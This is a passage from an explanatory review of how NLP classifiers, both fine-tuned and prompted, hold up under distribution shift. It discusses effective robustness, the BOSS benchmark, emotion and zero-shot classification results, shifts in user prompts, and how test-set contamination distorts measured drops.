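"More robust" can mean higher OOD accuracy, a smaller drop between ID and OOD data, or more effective robustness, which is OOD accuracy beyond what a model's ID accuracy predicts. Effective robustness comes from research on image classifiers. To calculate it, researchers test a set of reference models on both datasets and fit a line β that predicts OOD accuracy from ID accuracy. Then

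effective robustness = OOD accuracy − β(ID accuracy)

Suppose the reference models fit the line β(x) = 15 + 0.5x, with accuracies in percent:

| Model | ID | OOD | Drop | Predicted OOD | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical reference model | 90 | 60 | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| Weaker model | 70 | 50 | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| Larger model | 94 | 62 | 32 | 62 | 0 |
| Prompted model | 70 | 58 | 12 | 50 | +8 |

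The weaker model has a smaller drop than the typical one only because it does worse on familiar data. Only the prompted model has higher OOD accuracy than the line predicts. The larger model has the largest drop but also the highest OOD accuracy, so it is the best choice for a developer who wants the fewest errors on the new data.

Effective robustness is a reliable measure only if the line fits well. A straight line would fit the V-shaped relation between MultiNLI and ANLI scores in BOSS badly, for example. Prompted models are also hard to assess this way because their ID scores are usually below those of any well-trained reference model, so the line compares them with fine-tuned models that had too little data or training. A prompted model could score above the line just because it lacks knowledge that helps only on the source dataset, such as how that dataset's annotators separated "neutral"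 from "positive".

### Model size

Hendrycks and colleagues found that larger versions of BERT and ALBERT, a related model, did not have smaller gaps between ID and OOD scores, although larger image classifiers do. RoBERTa was more robust than BERT Large, which is about the same size, and they suggest its larger pretraining dataset may be the reason. DistilBERT was less robust than BERT. Pretrained models lost only 3 to 5 points between the two film review datasets, so there was little gap for a larger model to reduce there.

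In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) found that pretrained models do better on challenge sets because they generalise from the few training examples that contradict a shortcut, such as the 261 MultiNLI pairs that contradict the lexical overlap heuristic. When such examples were scarce, pretrained models did as badly as models trained from scratch. On this account, a stronger model can't help much unless the training data contains some exceptions to learn from.

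Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) tested more than 350 models on 16 question-answering datasets in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*. In many cases, in-distribution performance alone determined out-of-distribution performance, but zero-shot and in-context methods were more robust than full fine-tuning.

These conclusions are compatible because they concern different quantities. A larger model can move up the line, scoring higher on both datasets, while its gap stays the same and its effective robustness stays at zero. It can also improve a lot on a challenge set by learning from rare training examples, yet still lose as much as a smaller model on an ordinary change of genre.

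In BOSS, Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter T5 on the same tasks as their smaller reference T5. Both models averaged 90.5 on the source datasets for sentiment, toxicity, NLI and question answering, so their OOD scores can be compared directly, without a fitted line. The larger model averaged 57.1 on the 12 OOD sets and the smaller one 53.3. The larger model's advantage was 7.5 points on the four adversarial test sets and only 1.9 on the other eight. These averages exclude named entity recognition because the reference model for that task is not a T5.

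The larger T5 seems to have some effective robustness, mostly on data written or edited to fool models. It may have learned more from rare exceptions, or it may share fewer errors with the models that the adversarial examples targeted. Using the preprint's other set of toxicity scores for the smaller model reduces the average lead from 3.7 points to 2.8.

### Fine-tuned and prompted models on BOSS

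Yuan and colleagues also prompted several language models with nothing but an instruction. These are 2023 results, and the prompted models are now far behind current ones. The table gives accuracies for the three classification tasks, with the source dataset of each task first:

| Test set | Smaller T5, fine-tuned | T5-3B, fine-tuned | GPT-3.5, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Amazon** | 90.9 | 90.6 | 85.6 |
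| DynaSent | 47.4 | 51.1 | 74.5 |
| SemEval | 49.9 | 50.9 | 68.3 |
| SST | 75.2 | 74.1 | 77.0 |
| **Civil Comments** | 88.6 | 86.3 | 76.1 |
| AdvCivil | 50.7 | 60.8 | 80.6 |
| Implicit Hate | 62.3 | 63.1 | 52.7 |
| ToxiGen | 65.7 | 70.6 | 72.8 |
| **MultiNLI** | 89.4 | 90.6 | 68.8 |
| ANLI | 36.2 | 46.0 | 46.8 |
| ContractNLI | 37.1 | 44.6 | 50.8 |
| WANLI | 63.3 | 65.2 | 49.0 |

GPT-3.5 trails the smaller T5 on all three source datasets but beats it on seven of the nine corresponding OOD sets. However, it also trails on all three OOD sets for named entities and two of the three for question answering, so it wins on only 8 of the 15 overall. On ANLI, GPT-3.5 leads the smaller T5 by 10.6 points but T5-3B by only 0.9, so much of the apparent advantage of prompting there could be due to model size.

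The DynaSent result is more convincing because GPT-3.5 leads both fine-tuned models by more than 23 points on the same items. But the change from star ratings to annotators' labels may have favoured GPT-3.5, since only the T5 models had learned from star ratings.

The drops in score from Amazon to the other test sets are less informative than the scores on DynaSent. Without fine-tuning, T5-3B scored 84.6% on Amazon, 33.6% on DynaSent, 34.3% on SemEval and 37.7% on SST, and adding solved examples to the prompt changed none of these scores. The simplest explanation is that the model labeled almost every text positive. If so, about 85% of the Amazon test reviews are positive, compared with roughly a third of the texts in the other three sets.

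GPT-3.5's 85.6% on Amazon would then be only a point better than always answering "positive", while its 74.5% on DynaSent would be about 41 points better. Its accuracy is 11 points lower on DynaSent, but it may be no worse at recognising sentiment there. The smaller T5's 44-point drop also combines the effect of label shift with other effects. Macro-F1, which gives each class the same weight, would have been a better measure.

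### Models that give almost everyone the same label

A model's accuracies on Civil Comments and AdvCivil can be used to estimate how often it flags each kind of comment. With the earlier estimates that about 8% of the first dataset and 84% of the second are toxic, two equations are enough:

Civil Comments = 0.08h + 0.92(1 − f)

AdvCivil = 0.84h + 0.16(1 − f)

Here h is the share of toxic comments a model flags, and f is the share of harmless comments it flags. The calculation assumes that neither h nor f changes between the two datasets, which can't be exactly right because AdvCivil's edits are meant to fool models.

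| Model | Civil Comments (%) | AdvCivil (%) | Toxic comments flagged, h (%) | Harmless comments flagged, f (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller T5, fine-tuned | 88.6 | 50.7 | 43 | 7 |
| LLaMA-7B, zero-shot | 67.7 | 43.7 | 39 | 30 |
| LLaMA-7B, with examples | 89.7 | 20.2 | 6 | 3 |
| T0-3B, zero-shot | 10.6 | 80.9 | 96 | 97 |
| GPT-3.5, zero-shot | 76.1 | 80.6 | 82 | 24 |

On this estimate, LLaMA-7B with examples labels nearly every comment harmless. Adding the examples raised its accuracy on Civil Comments by 22 points but made it almost useless as a toxicity classifier. T0-3B instead flags nearly every comment as toxic.

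GPT-3.5 can clearly tell toxic from non-toxic comments. But its higher score on AdvCivil than on Civil Comments does not show unusual robustness, because a model that catches most toxic comments and also flags many non-toxic ones will score well on any dataset where most comments are toxic.

### Instruction tuning and examples in the prompt

T0-3B is a T5 model of the same size as T5-3B that its developers trained further on many tasks phrased as instructions. The zero-shot scores of the two models therefore give a fairly direct test of instruction tuning:

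| Task | T5-3B, source | T5-3B, OOD average | T0-3B, source | T0-3B, OOD average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 84.6 | 35.2 | 88.3 | 47.9 |
| NLI | 35.4 | 39.0 | 44.5 | 40.4 |
| Question answering | 46.6 | 17.9 | 80.8 | 45.2 |

On question answering, T0-3B scores 27 points higher than T5-3B on the OOD sets, but its drop from the source set is also larger (36 points against 29), which on its own would make instruction tuning look harmful. The gains also match T0's training tasks, which included review sentiment and question answering but not NLI. T0's training data included AdversarialQA, the dataset that BOSS calls AdvQA. The improvement is therefore better evidence that training on these tasks helped than that instruction tuning protects against shift in general.

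Solved examples from the source dataset raised GPT-3's average over all 15 OOD sets by 4.9 points and GPT-3.5's by 1.6. The gains were largest for named entities (10.1 and 5.3 points), a task that requires answers in an unusual format. The examples may have helped mainly by showing that format.

Replacing source examples with examples from the target dataset made little difference, as the small target drops for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 showed. For LLaMA-7B, the average change over ten OOD sets was less than 0.1 points. Yuan and colleagues write that target examples consistently gave LLaMA-7B worse results, but in their reported scores the model did better with target examples on SemEval, ToxiGen and NewsQA.

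### Current models on ten emotion datasets

There appear to be no published results for the leading current models on BOSS or GLUE-X. The closest recent substitute is *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026), a study of emotions in social media posts. Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues used ten datasets in five languages, with four labels: joy, sadness, anger and fear. They fine-tuned two multilingual encoders on each dataset and tested them on all the others. They also prompted several models that had no training on these datasets, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna with its reasoning turned off.

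The table gives average macro-F1, multiplied by 100, on the eight datasets that they used for every system:

| Model | Trained on the test dataset's labels | Trained on another dataset | Used as released |
|---|---|---|---|
| tabularisai encoder | 69.4 | 53.6 | 50.2 |
| XLM-EMO encoder | 69.0 | 59.6 | 61.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | – | – | 68.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | – | – | 53.3 |

The encoders lost about 16 and 9 points when moved to another dataset. Every dataset serves as both source and target, so differences in difficulty cancel out, as in the Domain Robustness benchmark. GPT-6 Luna scored far above the transferred encoders and close to those trained on the target dataset. Across all ten datasets, it scored one point below the tabularisai encoder trained on the target's labels, though a deficit of four points is also consistent with the data.

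XLM-EMO, which its developers had already trained on emotion data in 19 languages, performed worse after fine-tuning on the wrong dataset than without further fine-tuning. A narrow source dataset can evidently displace more general knowledge of the task. In the NLI experiments, fine-tuning Gemini 2.0 Flash on image captions similarly lowered its scores on the harder test sets. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) also recommends zero-shot use over fine-tuning on out-of-domain data for language models that grade other models' answers.

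The two models' averages are close, but the gap between them varies widely by dataset. GPT-6 Luna scored 85.4 on BRIGHTER's German posts, 14 points more than the tabularisai encoder trained on them. On GoEmotions, GPT-6 Luna scored 56.3 and the encoder scored 77.8. Piccolo and colleagues estimate that on a new dataset the difference could plausibly range from 24 points in the encoder's favour to 21 in GPT-6 Luna's.

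Part of the GoEmotions result may come from how the dataset defines joy. Its "joy" category merges many positive emotions, and the prompted models often labelled those posts as anger or sadness. An encoder can learn this convention from the 24,802 training posts. BRIGHTER has only 1,388 training posts for an encoder to learn from, but two other datasets of similar size showed no clear advantage for prompting.

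Small prompted models were much less reliable. Qwen3.5-2B's macro-F1 varied with the wording of the question and the order of the options, with an average standard deviation of 7.3 points across four versions of the prompt, compared with 1.3 points for GPT-6 Luna. Qwen3.5-2B also chose the first option about a third of the time, when a quarter would be expected. If researchers tested a small model with only one prompt, a drop of a few points on a new dataset is therefore weak evidence that the shift hurt its performance.

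Size alone doesn't explain this weakness. Strands Decider 2B starts from the same pretrained model as Qwen3.5-2B, but its developers trained it specifically to choose among listed options, partly by having it imitate a 4-billion-parameter model. It scored 9.7 points higher than Qwen3.5-2B over the ten datasets and matched the 4-billion-parameter model.

### How much fine-tuning gains from labelling rules

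A fine-tuned model may lead on its source dataset partly because it has learned that dataset's conventions. If so, some of its drop on other datasets is the loss of an advantage that was never general. In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) provide evidence for the first claim. On 46 English test sets from recent research papers, they replaced each published classifier with Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each listed answer. Their prompts contained the papers' label definitions but no solved examples.

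Jev matched or beat the published method on 12 of the 46 test sets, but on only 4 of the 38 where that method was trained on the dataset's own labels. On 18 of the 34 test sets where Jev did worse, Šuppa and Kopčan attribute the shortfall mainly to a labeling convention that isn't apparent from the label's name. In a dataset of implicit hate speech, for example, annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts promoting hate groups. Jev applied the label literally and assigned it to 85 posts, while the annotators had assigned it to 150.

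This explanation has some experimental support. Adding sentences that state such conventions to Jev's questions improved its scores by 2.5 points on average. Fully optimised questions improved them by 14.4 points, so unstated conventions may not be the whole problem. The causes are also judgements, which a language model drafted and one of the researchers checked.

Fine-tuning on labelled examples from the target dataset closes most of the gap. On 13 tasks where zero-shot Jev had fallen short of the published method, Šuppa and Kopčan fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B on 500 labelled examples, with more for validation. It closed a median 97% of the gap, compared with 59% for smaller encoders trained on the same labels. A large fine-tuned model can therefore learn a dataset's rules from few examples. The training and test data came from the same datasets, so the result doesn't show how well such a model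 would transfer.

*State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) also found that most prompted models matched or beat a fine-tuned BERT-type model on sentiment, where the labels are close to everyday words. Fine-tuned models beat most prompted models on genre and topic, where the categories depend on specific guidelines.

### Zero-shot scores on 22 datasets

BTZSC covers more kinds of classification. Aarab (2026), in *BTZSC*, tested 38 models on 22 English datasets for sentiment, topic, intent and emotion, without training on any of them. The models include language models of up to 12 billion parameters and three other types that compare a text with a description of each label:

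- **NLI classifiers** treat the text as a premise and the description as a hypothesis, then choose the label with the strongest entailment score.
- **Embedding models** convert the text and each description to vectors and choose the most similar pair.
- **Rerankers**, which developers normally use to sort search results, score how relevant each description is to the text.

The best model of each type had the following macro-F1 scores:

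| Type | Best model | Sentiment | Topic | Intent | Emotion | All datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reranker | Qwen3-Reranker-8B | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| Language model | Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| Embedding model | gte-large-en-v1.5 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| NLI classifier | DeBERTa-v3-large | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.60 |

Larger language models generally scored higher, from 0.28 at 270 million parameters to 0.67 at 12 billion, but the scores rose very unevenly with size. Qwen3-4B scored 0.65 and Llama-3.2-3B only 0.43, although both are instruction-tuned and similar in size. Embedding models gained little beyond a few hundred million parameters. Qwen's embedding model scored 0.58 with 0.6 billion parameters and 0.59 with 8 billion.

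Some of the low scores probably reflect the test procedure as much as the model. Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.46 on sentiment, where nearly all the datasets have two labels, yet it probably can tell a good review from a bad one. Aarab gave the language models a numbered or lettered list of answers and chose the option whose number or letter was the most probable next token. A small model can do badly in this format for reasons unrelated to the text, such as Qwen3.5-2B's preference for the first option.

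BTZSC measures how well a model performs a task given only a description of it, which is useful to anyone without labels. It doesn't measure a drop under shift, because no dataset serves as the source. The best reranker scores 0.92 on sentiment and 0.49 on emotion, but this difference can't be called a loss under shift, because one of the two emotion datasets has 32 categories, which makes the task itself much harder.

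### Shifts in what users ask

The requests that users send to a deployed assistant can change. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied this in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* with LENS, a framework built on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI models. They fine-tuned three open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on prompts from one period, user group or place, paired with the OpenAI models' responses, then tested them on prompts from another period, group or place.

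The evaluation compared each model with an "oracle", the same base model fine-tuned on prompts from the target period, group or place. GPT-4o judged which of the two answered each test prompt better. As with a target drop, both models answered the same test items, so difficulty alone can't explain a difference.

| Shift | Lost to the oracle (%) | Beat the oracle (%) | Tied (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
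| Later period | 44.4 | 37.1 | 15.9 |
| Different user group | 87.2 | 1.8 | 9.3 |
| Different place | 88.2 | 1.0 | 8.8 |

The abstract describes the result as large performance drops, with a "73% average loss". That figure is the average share of comparisons lost, not a 73% fall in answer quality. A model would lose 100% of comparisons even if the judge only slightly preferred the other answer each time.

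The average also combines very different results. Models trained on earlier prompts lost only somewhat more often than they won, while models trained on another user group almost never won. The measured shift doesn't explain this difference. Seegmiller and Preum measured it with MAUVE, which scores how similar two collections of text are, with 1 meaning nearly identical. User groups were slightly more similar (0.61) than time periods (0.54), and places were much less similar (0.05).

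Near-duplicate prompts might be part of the answer. Heavy users often sent variations of one template, and an oracle trained on some of those variations would do well on the rest, even though no test prompt appeared in its training data. A useful control would be the loss rate between two models trained on separate random samples of the same prompts. Seegmiller and Preum used random samples as a baseline for their similarity scores, but their tables of loss rates don't include this baseline.

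Model size made almost no difference to the advantage of training on the right prompts. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 lost 44.1%, 87.8% and 88.5% of comparisons under the three kinds of shift, and the 14-billion-parameter version lost 45.1%, 89.2% and 88.3%. Each model was compared with an oracle of its own size, so the larger one could still have written better answers in absolute terms. Both models are small by current standards. The task is writing answers rather than choosing labels, so the loss rates can't be compared with drops in classification accuracy.

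### Contamination

A test set can be out-of-distribution for the examples in a prompt and still resemble the model's training data. Many datasets in this field have been public for years, often as files that list each text with its label. Review sites are a problem even without those files, because their pages usually show the star rating next to the review. Training a model to predict the text of these pages is close to training it on the test task, possibly with the same reviews.

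A simple calculation shows how this distorts a measured drop. If a model would be right on a share a of new items, and has memorised the answers to a share m of the test set, then

measured accuracy = (1 − m) · a + m

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 70% on both the source and the target. If it has memorised a fifth of the target test set, it scores 76% there, and the source drop becomes −6 points. If it has memorised a fifth of the source test set instead, the measured drop is 6 points, even though its true accuracy is the same on both. Contamination can therefore create false effective robustness or hide real effective robustness, depending on which dataset leaked.

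Yuan and colleagues accept that contamination may have inflated the prompted models' scores on BOSS. They conclude that researchers can confirm only temporal shift for such models, by using data released after the pretraining data was collected. Aarab avoided models whose documentation lists BTZSC's datasets as labelled training data, but acknowledges that undocumented overlap may remain.

The emotion results give a little indirect evidence that memorised labels don't fully explain GPT-6 Luna's performance. Compared with fine-tuned encoders, the model did worst on GoEmotions, a likely candidate for contamination because it has been public since 2020 and is widely used. It did best on BRIGHTER, which was released in 2025. This doesn't rule out contamination on the other datasets, and a model can see a dataset in training without memorising its labels.

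Time-stamped data allows a more direct check. *MADE* (Agarwal, Wenzel and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of medical device problem reports published by the US Food and Drug Administration. Models must assign each report several labels from a list of 1,154. The training reports date from 2015 to 2023 and the test reports from July 2024 to June 2025. Because the agency keeps publishing reports, researchers can replace the test set when newer models may have seen the old one.

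On these later reports, a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B had a macro-F1 of 0.54. The best prompted model overall, Qwen3-235B, scored 0.44 with ten similar training reports in its prompt. The much smaller model thus kept its advantage on later data after training on almost 299,000 labelled reports. This result can't be used to estimate how much contamination raised prompted models' scores on older benchmarks, because assigning hundreds of specialised codes is a very different task from recognising sentiment.

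MADE also omits new categories of device problem, which a real system would face, because Agarwal and colleagues fixed the list of labels in December 2023 and discarded any added later.

New data can also be harder than old data, so a lower score on it doesn't prove memorisation. A better test would use old and new items from the same source, labelled under the same rules, and compare the large model with a small classifier whose entire training data is known. If the large model's score fell much more than the classifier's on the new items, memorisation would be a more likely explanation than difficulty.
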